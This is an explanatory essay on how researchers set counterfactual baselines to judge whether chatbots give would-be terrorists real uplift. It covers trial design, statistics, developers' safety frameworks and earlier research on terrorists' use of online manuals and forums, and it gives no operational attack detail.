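# Counterfactual baselines for judging whether chatbots give terrorists real uplift

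## What uplift means and how a baseline measures it

In AI safety, uplift is the difference between what a person can achieve with a chatbot and what they could achieve without it. The term comes up most often in debates about misuse, especially about whether AI systems make it easier for terrorists to carry out attacks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all published safety frameworks that tie a model's release to risk thresholds, and a finding of uplift can lead to extra safeguards or a delayed release.

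Suppose a man asks a chatbot a question that any moderator would class as dangerous, and it gives him a correct and detailed answer. How much this helps him depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person and plan without the chatbot. If he would have found the same answer with a search engine ten minutes later, the chatbot has saved him ten minutes. It has helped him a good deal more if he would otherwise have found five contradictory answers and trusted the wrong one, even though the chatbot's text is the same in both cases.

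A harmless example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* describes two experiments in which people answered questions about US crime rates and vaccine safety after exploring the topics with ChatGPT, searching the web, or doing no research. The ChatGPT users answered more accurately than the people who had done no research, but the researchers detected no difference in accuracy between them and the people who had searched the web, and so no uplift over a search engine.

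### The definition

For a given person, task and period of time, the definition can be written as a subtraction:

*Uplift = probability of success with the chatbot and all other sources − probability of success with the other sources alone*

The other sources (web search, manuals, forums, other people) appear on both sides of the formula because someone who gets a chatbot still has the internet.

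Published definitions of uplift compare a model's help with what is publicly available, but they differ in what they measure. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse, defines uplift as the increase in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out such misuse that is attributable to the model, relative to public tools alone. A 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point defines it in terms of information, as the difference between what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources and what the model provides. The article says that "confident nonsense carries no uplift" and counts speed and reliability as part of the difference.

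A chatbot's false answers can be worse than no help. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), invented details about the laboratory equipment badly confused volunteers with AI access. Subtracting the baseline result from the result with AI can therefore give a negative number, which makes the word "uplift" somewhat misleading. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the term a misnomer for this reason in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, an interview study with 16 people who run such trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or zero, and notes that organisations use "uplift" in conflicting ways. OpenAI, for instance, has used it for the improvement from one version of a model to the next, which involves no human user.

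### What the help may consist of

Chatbots may rarely provide information a person would not have found, because so much is already public. The International AI Safety Report 2026, in a passage that ASIS International quotes, emphasizes AI systems "combining and interpreting existing complex information" and tailoring advice to a particular activity. This kind of help may save a user weeks even when all the information is public.

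The formula counts time saved only when it helps people meet the deadline. Suppose a task takes people ten days with web search and two days with a chatbot. If a trial allows two weeks, everybody succeeds and the measured uplift is zero, but if it allows three days, the measured uplift is very large. Researchers who care about speed have to set a realistic time limit or record how long people take.

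A chatbot may also correct errors. This makes success more likely even if the chatbot provides no hard-to-find facts, and it helps most when a person working alone would not notice the mistake.

A model's effect on a user's confidence is harder to measure. The article for the Combating Terrorism Center argues that a model which withholds technical instructions may still "dissolve a hesitation" or make the user feel that someone takes the project seriously, and that such nudges add up over a long exchange. If so, the model partly affects whether a person tries at all, which a trial cannot detect if it recruits volunteers and tells all of them to attempt the task.

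### Difference and ratio

In an invented example, 12% of attempts succeed without the chatbot and 15% succeed with it. The difference is 3 percentage points, which sounds very small. The ratio is 15 divided by 12, or 1.25, so a reporter could also correctly write in a headline that the chatbot makes success 25% more likely. The two figures sound so different because the ratio leaves out how common success was without the chatbot.

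Medical researchers know this problem well and often add a third measure, the odds ratio, which divides the odds of success in one group by the odds in the other. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The table adds an invented example with a rarer outcome and a real, harmless trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, in which 34 students had a chatbot and 34 did not.

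| | Without chatbot | With chatbot | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 12% | 15% | 3 points | 1.25 | 1.29 |
| Invented, rare outcome | 0.12% | 0.15% | 0.03 points | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Correct diagnosis by medical students | 32.4% | 77.5% | 45.1 points | 2.4 | 7.0 (adjusted) |

The two invented rows have the same ratio, but in 10,000 attempts the chatbot adds 300 successes in one and 3 in the other. A newspaper could report the students' result as "more than twice as likely", or as "seven times as likely" if someone misread the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. On one of the test cases, 85.3% of the chatbot group and none of the control group chose the right diagnosis. The difference is 85.3 percentage points, but the ratio is undefined because the control group's rate is zero.

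Successful attacks are rare, and *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* warns that relative measures can exaggerate an effect when outcomes are rare. CONSORT, the reporting guideline for medical trials, calls for both an absolute and a relative figure, but *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* found that only 8% of the trials it reviewed gave both. As a simpler remedy, the same review suggests printing each group's success rate next to whichever measure the researchers prefer. The difference between the two rates is usually more useful for judging public safety, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of extra successes. A 3-point difference means about one more success for every 33 attempts.

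### How a control arm replaces the counterfactual

Nobody can observe uplift directly in one person, because a person cannot do the same task for the first time both with a chatbot and without one.

When people work first without the chatbot and then with it, their plans also improve because they have had more time. In a study by Gupta and colleagues, one of the three groups wrote a plan on one day and revised it with the model on another. The group that never had the model did not return for a second day, so the comparison cannot separate the model's contribution from that of the extra time.

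Comparing people who use chatbots with people who do not is no better, because early users of a new tool tend to be more skilled or more motivated and might have done better without it.

A randomised controlled trial avoids both problems by assigning participants at random either to have access to the chatbot or to join a control arm that works without it. Random assignment spreads skill, patience and schooling about evenly between large groups, so the control arm's success rate estimates what the chatbot group would have achieved without the chatbot. That rate is the baseline, the measured stand-in for the counterfactual. (Paskov and colleagues use "baseline" more narrowly, for reference points that allow comparison across studies or over time.) The measured uplift depends on what help the control arm is allowed, such as a search engine, an older chatbot or a knowledgeable friend.

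The result is an average for the whole group, which can mislead in the case of terrorism because the few people a chatbot helps may be the ones who matter. If a chatbot makes no difference to 95 people in 100 and turns certain failure into certain success for the other five, average uplift is 5 percentage points, even though each person's chance of success rose by either 0 or 100 points.

The comparison also depends on the control arm not using chatbots. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for AI evaluations (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), points out that participants can use commercial AI tools after hours, whereas patients in a drug trial can seldom get an unreleased drug on their own. If half the control arm in the invented example used a chatbot and benefited as much as the participants who were given one, the control arm's success rate would rise to 13.5%, and the measured uplift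 would fall from 3 points to 1.5.

### Reading the result of a trial

Suppose a trial puts 200 people in each arm, and 30 succeed with the chatbot and 24 without it, which is again 15% and 12%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. In this trial the interval runs from roughly −4 to +10 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a chatbot that slightly lowers the success rate and with one that nearly doubles it.

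A test of statistical significance gives a yes-or-no result from the same data. Researchers calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide if the chatbot made no difference, and by convention call the result significant if that probability is below 5%. Here it is about 38%, so the result is not significant.

This trial was too small to tell whether there was uplift, so it would be a mistake to report that it "found no uplift". A trial needs about 2,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 12% to 15%. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. Studies that score performance on a scale can use fewer people than studies that count successes, but most would still miss a gap of a few points.

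The opposite mistake is to treat every statistically significant result as important, since a large enough trial will detect a trivial effect. Gupta and colleagues therefore set two conditions for what they call material uplift. The difference must be significant at the 5% level after correcting for the number of comparisons, and it must be at least 10% of the scale. Both conditions must hold for plans written from scratch and for plans revised with the model's help. On a scale of 0 to 100% likelihood of success, a rise of 3 points would fail this test however many people took part. Whether it should fail depends on the potential harm, since a 3-point rise may be worth worrying about if the plan is to kill hundreds of people.

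Researchers disagree about how much to rely on formal hypothesis tests in uplift studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims, and more attention to the size of the effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that these tests make no sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe how the AI system changes people's work. Such description is valuable, and it brought the invented equipment details to light. But a developer needs a comparison group to learn whether the volunteers would have done as well with a search engine.

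### Three levels of claim

People who say that a chatbot gives terrorists uplift may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that its answer contains more than a search would return, that a person performs a task better with it, or that attacks become more frequent or deadlier. The closest published parallel is in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023), which divides safety evaluation into capability, human interaction and systemic impact.

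The Amazon study shows that a model can give expert-level answers without giving its users material uplift. Experts graded plans by 527 participants with little training, without knowing who had used the model, and also rated the instruction the model gave. That instruction reached expert level in 69% of the sampled chemical conversations and 68% of the radiological ones, so someone who read only the conversations would have predicted the same result for both. But only the radiological part met the conditions for material uplift. In the chemical part, the model brought no detectable gain on the scientific side, and its gain on the operational side fell short of the threshold. Amazon ran these tests before release and reports that, after it added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

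A chatbot that only repeats sentences from the public web may still improve performance if it picks out the right ones and puts them in order. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed stressed that researchers have to restrict the routes an attacker might take to study anything at all, so a trial that finds no improvement on one route does not rule out improvement on others.

The gap between better performance and more attacks is even wider. No participant in the Amazon study carried out a plan, and the likelihoods of success were expert estimates. An attacker also needs materials, money and nerve, and has to avoid the police. The number of successful attacks depends on how many people try as well as how often they succeed, and a trial of task performance measures only the second. With 100 attempts, a rise in the success rate from 12% to 15% means 15 successes instead of 12. If chatbots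 also encouraged another 20 people to try, there would be 18. If developers noticed what some users were asking and alerted the police, there might be fewer than 12.

Policy discussions usually focus on this last claim, which has the least evidence behind it. They often call it marginal risk, meaning the risk a technology adds to that already posed by existing tools. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, summarizes the report's findings on chemical and biological attacks. According to the report, as summarized there, AI systems can produce laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments, but there is substantial uncertainty about how much this raises the real-world risk of such attacks, given the practical barriers to making the weapons.

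## Which alternative the chatbot should be compared with

The same chatbot can show large uplift in one trial and almost none in another, depending on what the control group uses. Suppose 20% of people complete a task with a new chatbot and a search engine. If 8% of the control group complete it with a search engine that has no AI features, uplift is 12 percentage points. If the control group's search engine also shows AI summaries and 14% succeed, uplift is 6 points. If the control group has last year's chatbot and 19% succeed, uplift is 1 point. All three results would be correct, and each would help with a different decision.

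### The candidates and the decisions they inform

A search engine without AI is the right baseline for measuring what chatbots in general have added. Legislators need this comparison when considering whether to regulate chatbots at all, and developers need it to decide whether a model has become dangerous enough for special safeguards. The comparison is getting harder to make because search engines now put AI summaries above their results, and researchers have to keep these from the control group.

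Search with AI summaries is closer to what people would use today if a chatbot refused to answer them. This baseline suits a developer who wants to know what refusals achieve while the rest of the internet stays as it is. But the result is easy to misread. If the summaries help as much as the chatbot does, the trial will find no uplift, and a newspaper may report that AI makes no difference even though both groups had AI.

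A determined attacker would also look for manuals and ask questions in forums. Researchers who give the control group access to both can help a government decide where to spend its money. If that group does as well as people who also have the chatbot, stricter chatbot safeguards will achieve little while the manuals and forums remain online.

Some attackers can ask a person for help, such as an experienced member of their group or a handler abroad. Researchers can test how a chatbot compares with this help in two ways. They can give a chatbot to people who already have an expert, which shows whether an organised group gains anything from it. Or they can give some people a chatbot and others an expert, which shows whether the chatbot can replace the expert. The second test does not measure uplift as the formula defines it, because only one of the two groups has an expert, but it matters for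 people who act alone. It also matters to the police, who can sometimes discover a plot through messages between a plotter and a handler, because a plotter who asks a chatbot instead sends fewer of these messages.

The old version of a chatbot is the natural baseline for a developer about to replace it with a new one. If the new version gives terrorists almost no additional help, the old safeguards may be enough, provided they were enough before.

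An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run, and which nobody can effectively withdraw. A company can use one as a baseline to judge how much it would achieve by withholding a similar model of its own. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new language model with other available models can be valuable, but argues against relying on that alone. A provider can very quickly withdraw a closed model (one that people can use only through the provider's own service). If a developer publishes weights because a similar closed model is already available, it is comparing a permanent release with one that may be temporary.

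Companies have not agreed on a common baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they use earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models, so two companies can both report "low marginal risk" and mean different things.

### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) present the best-known method for such comparisons in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They designed it for open-weight models, which they call open foundation models. An earlier policy brief by some of the same researchers, summarized in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), recommended judging these models relative to closed models or earlier technologies.

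The framework has six steps. As an invented illustration, suppose an extremist group wants to translate its recruitment leaflets with an open-weight model.

1. Specify the threat model: who would misuse the model, how, and for what purpose. Here, a small group without translators wants its leaflets in six languages.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open-weight models. The group could already use free translation software or ask a bilingual supporter.
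3. Analyse the defences that exist without them. Social media companies already remove such leaflets, and the police may watch the accounts that post them.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk. Researchers could ask native speakers to compare the model's translations of some harmless leaflets with those from ordinary software.
5. Analyse how difficult it would be to defend against the added risk. If the model only makes the text smoother, moderators can work as before, but if the group publishes ten times as many leaflets, companies may need more moderators.
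6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analyst may have assumed that the group owns a computer that can run the model, or that readers care about good grammar.

A trial like those in the previous section would cover only the second and fourth steps and would leave out the defences.

Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to review research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found too little evidence to characterize the marginal risk of open-weight models relative to older technologies. They also found that past studies had covered different steps and made different assumptions, which explained some of the disagreement between researchers. In some cases the framework gave reasons to think the marginal risk was low, but where evidence was missing, the risk could have been low or high. Models have also become far more capable since early 2024.

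### How total risk can climb unnoticed

In the second step, the analyst must decide whether "existing risk" includes the risk from models that came out last year. If it does, each new model faces an easier test than the one before. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, citing Alaga and Chen (2025), warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic in which risk rises across the whole industry without anyone detecting it.

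Suppose a developer releases a model only if it raises attackers' success rate by no more than 2 percentage points over the previous model. The table shows five invented successive releases, each of which raises the rate by the full 2 points.

| | Success rate | Rise over previous row | Rise over 2021 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 10% | | |
| Model 1 | 12% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Model 2 | 14% | 2 points | 4 points |
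| Model 3 | 16% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Model 4 | 18% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Model 5 | 20% | 2 points | 10 points |

Every model passes, yet the success rate has doubled. A limit of 5 points over the tools of 2021 would have stopped Model 3.

The small steps are also much harder to detect. A trial would need about 3,800 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 12%, but only about 200 to detect the rise from 10% to 20%. A developer who runs trials of ordinary size and always compares a model with its predecessor could therefore find "no significant uplift" five times in a row.

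If the rule allows a percentage increase instead of a fixed number of points, the increases compound. With an allowance of 10% per release, risk can more than double after eight releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns of this kind of exponential growth and calls judging each open-weight release by the last one "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

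Medical researchers have studied the same problem under the name "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulates a manufacturer who keeps submitting slightly altered diagnostic software. Each version gets a little worse on either sensitivity (the share of sick people it identifies) or specificity (the share of healthy people it clears), and improves by half as much on the other. Because the manufacturer alternates between the two, the software gradually gets worse on both. When the simulated regulator compared each version only with the last approved one, the final version was significantly worse than the original on both measures. When it compared each version with all earlier approved ones, it kept the decline under control. The researchers set up the simulation to produce a decline, so it shows that comparing only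 with the last approved version can fail, but not how often it does.

A comparison with the previous model still correctly measures how much a single release adds. If Model 4 is already available and will remain so, releasing Model 5 adds 2 points. But five small increases like this are not evidence that the total increase is small.

### Reference years in developers' safety frameworks

A developer can prevent this climb by fixing the comparison at a particular year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out when a model needs extra safeguards, does this for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". (These novices have a basic relevant technical background, so they may know more than the novices in some trials.) ChatGPT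 came out in November 2022, so the baseline is a world in which the public hardly used chatbots. OpenAI also gives 2021 as an example in its general test for which dangers to track, and uses 2024 as the reference year for AI that speeds up AI research.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, repeats the 2021 clause but also uses other baselines. Its lowest risk tier covers models with minimal advantage over public information or search engines. Its example of the next tier is help that resembles a conversation with an expert and that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet or in manuals.

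The clause may change soon. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI was still applying the framework's thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the highest level for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, is worded more loosely. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns models that "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make known kinds of weapon, and it names no year. The higher one concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote to the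 word "otherwise" gives the example of a world "with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". The year is therefore only an illustration, and the main baseline is a human expert. The best models of 2023 were already capable chatbots, so Anthropic's example leaves out help they could give, which OpenAI's clause would count.

Neither company sets a threshold for conventional terrorism in these documents. OpenAI reserves its *Preparedness Framework* for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, which few conventional attacks approach. Anyone testing whether chatbots help with such attacks therefore has no company rule for choosing a baseline.

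A fixed year has the advantage of keeping the help from earlier chatbots in the measured uplift. The rise for Model 5 in the table would be 10 points no matter how many models came before it, and its developer could not shrink that figure by releasing a slightly weaker model first. Results from different years are also easier to compare.

The main disadvantage of a 2021 baseline is that researchers cannot recreate the conditions of that year. They can switch off AI features, but websites have changed, and volunteers who have used chatbots for years may remember what they learned from them. Progress that has nothing to do with AI can also look like uplift. If somebody publishes a clearer textbook in 2024 and a chatbot is trained on it, researchers who compare the chatbot with 2021 will attribute the textbook's help to the chatbot. Also, once most models exceed a threshold based on 2021, that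 threshold no longer separates a release that adds a great deal from one that adds nothing.

A company can also change the baseline year it has fixed. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and Anthropic (2026) lists a revision of the threshold for novel weapons as recently as May.

A trial with three arms could largely remove the need to choose between a fixed and a current baseline. In the example at the start of this section, 8% succeeded with search alone, 19% with last year's chatbot and 20% with the new one. Researchers could report that chatbots add 12 points in total and that the new one accounts for 1 of them. The first figure would help in deciding which safeguards chatbots need, and the second would show the effect of releasing the new one.

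### When another model already gives the same help

Developers sometimes defend a release by pointing out that a rival's model can already do the same thing. Suppose two companies each offer a chatbot that raises attackers' success rate from 10% to 16%. If only one company withdraws its chatbot, attackers use the other and the rate stays at 16%. If both withdraw, it falls to 10%. Each company can truthfully claim that its model has zero marginal risk, even though the two models together raise the success rate by 6 percentage points.

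The rival's model makes withdrawing the new one pointless as long as the rival does nothing, but it does not make the new one harmless in any ordinary sense. A regulator with power over both companies should therefore consider their models together. If the second model is open-weight, the regulator has fewer options, because nobody can withdraw it and the 6 points will remain until defences improve.

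Even then, the argument works only if people would switch. An open-weight model may match a closed one in a laboratory test and still be little use to someone who lacks a suitable computer or the patience to set it up. Suppose 100 people use a closed chatbot in their attempts and 16 succeed. If the company withdraws it, half of them move to an equally good open-weight model and the other half go back to search, where the success rate is 10%. About 13 then succeed, so the withdrawal prevents about 3 attacks even though the same help was available elsewhere. However, the company can no longer alert the police to people who have moved to a model on their own computers.

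Anthropic bases its current policy partly on this problem of substitution. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the risk report. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about such constraints is better than promises a company will not keep. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse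 to weaken their own commitments.

OpenAI assesses how dangerous a model is separately from deciding what safeguards it needs. Because the "High" level for biological and chemical weapons is defined relative to 2021, a rival's release cannot move a model below that level, but it may lead OpenAI to require weaker safeguards. The company must first confirm that a rival has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

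These conditions prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but they allow it to weaken its safeguards as the least careful developer does, as long as it stays more careful. How far they could weaken depends largely on how the company judges a "meaningful" increase. If it compares each change with a world that rivals have already made more dangerous, safeguards could weaken in small steps, just as the success rate in the table rose in small steps.

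## What manuals, forums and search already give an attacker, and what they leave out

A baseline without chatbots, such as OpenAI's "tools available in 2021", still leaves an attacker with manuals, forums and web search. Terrorism researchers studied how much these help long before ChatGPT. They found a great deal of instruction online, but much less evidence that it made anyone a competent attacker.

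### How much instruction was available

After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the US Congress ordered a study of how easily the public could find bomb-making instructions and whether criminals used them. The US Department of Justice (1997) set up a committee of lawyers and federal investigators for the study. A quick search of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications containing such instructions, the FBI's explosives unit had collected another 48, and one committee member found more than 110 texts on a single website.

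The committee had more trouble with the second question. Between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered instructions that the suspects had taken from the internet. The department treats possession of such texts as strong circumstantial evidence that a suspect used them. That is reasonable, but use is weak evidence of uplift, because a suspect without the internet could have gone to a library. Bombings in the United States also increased almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the department admitted it had no data on what share of the increase, if any, was due to published instructions.

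Congress later made it a crime to teach or distribute such information, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. But the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains that the law applies only to people who intend the information to serve a violent federal crime or know that the recipient plans one. The law could not remove the material from libraries or the web, so it stayed in the baseline.

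Stenersen's *The Internet* (2008) examined whether the web had become a "virtual training camp" for al-Qaeda. The largest collection of manuals it describes held about 300 Arabic documents in 2004, totaling some 10,000 pages. The collection's homepage had counted more than 390,000 visits by April 2007.

She also sorted 764 threads from the training section of a large forum, which held only about 4% of the forum's threads. Most of the "experts" who answered questions seemed to have little or no practical experience, and many participants appeared to be curious teenagers. Some members compiled manuals without knowing enough to check them. Others knew too little to point out the mistakes and praised almost any training material, whatever its quality.

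Stenersen concludes that the internet was a "pre-school of jihad" rather than a university. Sympathisers used it for basic material alongside older ways of training, and al-Qaeda made little organised effort to teach anyone through it. She looked only at public websites, so better teaching may have gone on in private messages, but research on terrorist cells supports her conclusion. Nesser (2008), in *How did Europe's Global Jihadis Obtain Training for their Militant Causes?*, found that jihadis in Western Europe still wanted real-life military training after they lost their camps in Afghanistan to the invasion. Stenersen quotes his finding that, with one possible exception, no cell had developed its abilities solely online.

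### Whether attacks increased as the internet spread

In *Why the Internet is Not Increasing Terrorism* (2014), the political scientist David Benson found no rise in completed transnational attacks, meaning those that cross borders, to match the spread of the internet. If the internet had given terrorists a great deal of uplift, one might expect attacks to have become more common as more people went online.

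Benson also listed al-Qaeda's attacks from 1995 to 2011 and used casualties to measure what the group could do. *The Internet Does Not Increase Terrorism* (Bailey, 2014) reports that casualties fell steeply after the attacks of 1998 and 2001, and that Benson attributes most of the fall to the loss of safe havens in Sudan and Afghanistan. Local organisations carried out almost all of al-Qaeda's successful attacks after 2005. Some of its affiliates operated in countries such as Mali and Niger, where less than 3% of the population used the internet.

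According to Benson, most analysts overrate the internet because they start with an attack, find that the attackers went online, and credit the internet with the result. But nearly everybody goes online, so we should expect terrorists to do so too, just as we would expect earlier terrorists to have used the telephone. People can make the same mistake about attackers who have used chatbots.

Benson's own comparison has no control group either. Governments spent far more on counterterrorism after 2001, which could have hidden an effect of the internet. Suppose there would have been 100 attacks without the internet or the extra spending. If the internet raised that number by a fifth and better policing then halved it, the total would have fallen to 60, but without the internet it would have been 50. Benson argues that security services gain at least as much from the internet as terrorists do.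 If he is right, the internet may not have made the public less safe overall, but it could still have helped individual attackers. His result also leaves out purely local terrorism, which accounts for most attacks.

### What convicted terrorists did online

The most detailed figures on individuals come from *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2017). It draws on press reports, court documents and other public sources to record the behaviour of 223 people who were convicted of terrorism in the United Kingdom, or died carrying out an attack there, between 1990 and 2014. It leaves out Irish republicans, whose online activity the press rarely mentioned.

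| Online activity | Share of the 223 |
|---|---|
| Any activity linked to radicalisation or attack planning | 61% |
| Learned about some aspect of the intended activity | 54% |
| Prepared an attack with online resources | 32% |
| Communicated with other radicals | 29% |
| Overcame a hurdle in planning an attack | 10% |
| Chose a target after online research | 9% |

Learning online became more common over time and reached 76% of cases since 2012. A baseline set in 2021 would therefore probably include more online learning than the table shows.

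The 10% who overcame a hurdle are the most relevant to uplift, but the figure could be wrong in either direction. The true share may be higher, because the researchers recorded a behaviour as absent when their sources did not mention it, and newspapers seldom report how a plotter solved a technical problem. But some of these people would have solved the problem another way, and solving it did not guarantee success. Gill and colleagues give the example of the two plotters behind the 2007 car bombings in London and Glasgow, which failed.

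The same article summarizes earlier research in which two of its authors concluded that the internet had changed how lone terrorists learned but had not increased their number. If the internet mainly replaced older sources, its uplift could be small even though three-quarters of recent offenders had learned from it.

People turned to the internet more when their plans were harder. Of those who plotted against government targets, 83% had learned online, compared with about 52% of those with civilian targets, so they were about 1.6 times as likely to have done so. The 52% is derived from the article's odds ratio of 4.50, which the article describes as 4.50 times more likely.

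The article contradicts itself on whether people acting alone were more likely than cell members to learn online. The results section says they were, with an odds ratio of 2.64, and suggests this was because they had no colleagues to ask. The summary at the front says cell members were more likely to do so. The article is clearer that few people replaced human contact with the web. Those who learned online were more likely to have met fellow extremists in person, and cases that took place entirely online were rare.

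### Techne and metis

Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, offers an explanation of why extensive instruction produced little competence. He uses two Greek words, techne and metis, to distinguish two kinds of knowledge. Techne is abstract technical knowledge that a writer can set down in "small, explicit, logical steps", as the National Institute of Justice quotes the definition. It is the same everywhere, so a person can learn it either from a manual or in a training camp. Metis is practical knowledge that depends on the situation. People learn it through experience, and written instructions convey it poorly. People debating AI usually call it tacit knowledge.

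Baking bread takes both kinds of knowledge. A recipe gives the quantities and the oven temperature, which is techne. An experienced baker can also feel that the dough is too wet and knows how to fix it, which is metis. A beginner with the same recipe may bake a dense loaf and not know why.

Kenney argues that the internet spreads techne (technical knowledge that can be written down) well and metis (practical skill learned by doing) badly, and that this is probably one reason al-Qaeda and similar groups made so little use of the internet for training. His evidence includes five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, which he describes in the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010). The longer *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008) draws on interviews with officials and current and former militants.

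One of Kenney's examples is the failed 2007 plot by medical doctors. He takes their failure as a sign that well-educated people do not necessarily make good terrorists. The plotters could understand written instructions and had looked up techniques online, so a lack of techne is not the obvious explanation. The 2008 Mumbai attack, by contrast, succeeded, and a terrorism expert cited by the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the attackers could never have carried it out without training in a physical camp.

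Such cases make Kenney's argument plausible but don't prove it. Plots also fail because of bad luck or alert bystanders, and trained attackers may have more money and support than untrained ones, as well as more practice. To test the argument properly, researchers would have to give the same instructions to people with and without practical experience and compare the results, which they can do only with harmless tasks.

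### What reading does not supply

A manual can list materials, but the reader still has to pay for them and get them without arousing suspicion. The difficulty of getting materials can also affect how much he needs to read. Earlier research summarized by Gill and colleagues found that people who acted alone in the United States were less likely to learn online than those elsewhere, possibly because firearms were easier to get in the United States.

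Practice takes time, privacy and a willingness to fail, and a plotter who fails may injure himself or attract the police. The Justice Department describes two boys, aged 11 and 14, who were badly burned in 1996 while following instructions from the internet. According to Stenersen, even a jihadist strategist who urged followers to train at home warned them to do the most dangerous work only under experienced supervision.

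Readers must also decide which sources to believe. Stenersen found that some manuals were misleading or wrong, and that there were so many that a beginner would struggle to pick out the good ones. One forum member suspected that somebody had planted errors in a series of lessons to harm whoever followed them, and the readers who needed the lessons lacked the experience to check.

Forum members knew that intelligence services were watching, so they discouraged one another from revealing personal information. This made it harder to get advice that fitted their circumstances. Stenersen thinks that members of real cells may have stayed away because of the surveillance, which would help explain why the forums' experts were so inexperienced.

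Finally, a plotter needs the nerve to go through with an attack. Training with other people can build confidence and loyalty as well as skill, and Gill and colleagues found that face-to-face contact remained important for most offenders. Online material can still influence the decision to act. Gill and colleagues report that 14% of the offenders chose violence after seeing something online, although the researchers often could not tell how long after seeing it they made that choice.

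### Whether a chatbot narrows the gap

These studies cover manuals, which cannot answer questions, and forums, where the answers were often poor. In 1996, a user of an online discussion group complained that a posted recipe had nearly blown his arms off. Another user replied that it was his own fault and told him to stop whining. A chatbot willing to help could have asked him what he did and explained where he went wrong.

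The main argument against applying the older findings to chatbots is that a chatbot can supply some of the practical knowledge that manuals leave out. Some of that knowledge is missing only because nobody wrote it down, or because the right advice depends on the reader's situation. A chatbot can ask about that situation, compare contradictory sources and answer unlimited follow-up questions. Someone who is stuck may need only one correction to continue, and before chatbots he would have had to find and trust a knowledgeable person to get it.

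The argument is weaker for skills that depend on touch or quick judgement. A chatbot can tell a baker that sticky dough needs more flour, but he still has to learn by feel when dough is too sticky. It can also correct only the mistakes that the user notices and describes, or shows it in a picture. If it invents an answer, a beginner will find the error as hard to spot as one in a bad manual. Advice also doesn't provide materials or hours of practice.

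A trial could test the argument with a harmless proxy task that needs similar skills. Everyone would get the same correct written instructions and a search engine. One group would have nothing else, a second would also have a chatbot, and a third would also have an experienced person to ask. Suppose 10% of the first group succeed, 40% of the second and 50% of the third. The chatbot would then have raised the success rate by 30 percentage points, three-quarters as much as the expert did. If only 12% of the second group succeeded, the chatbot would have added very little.

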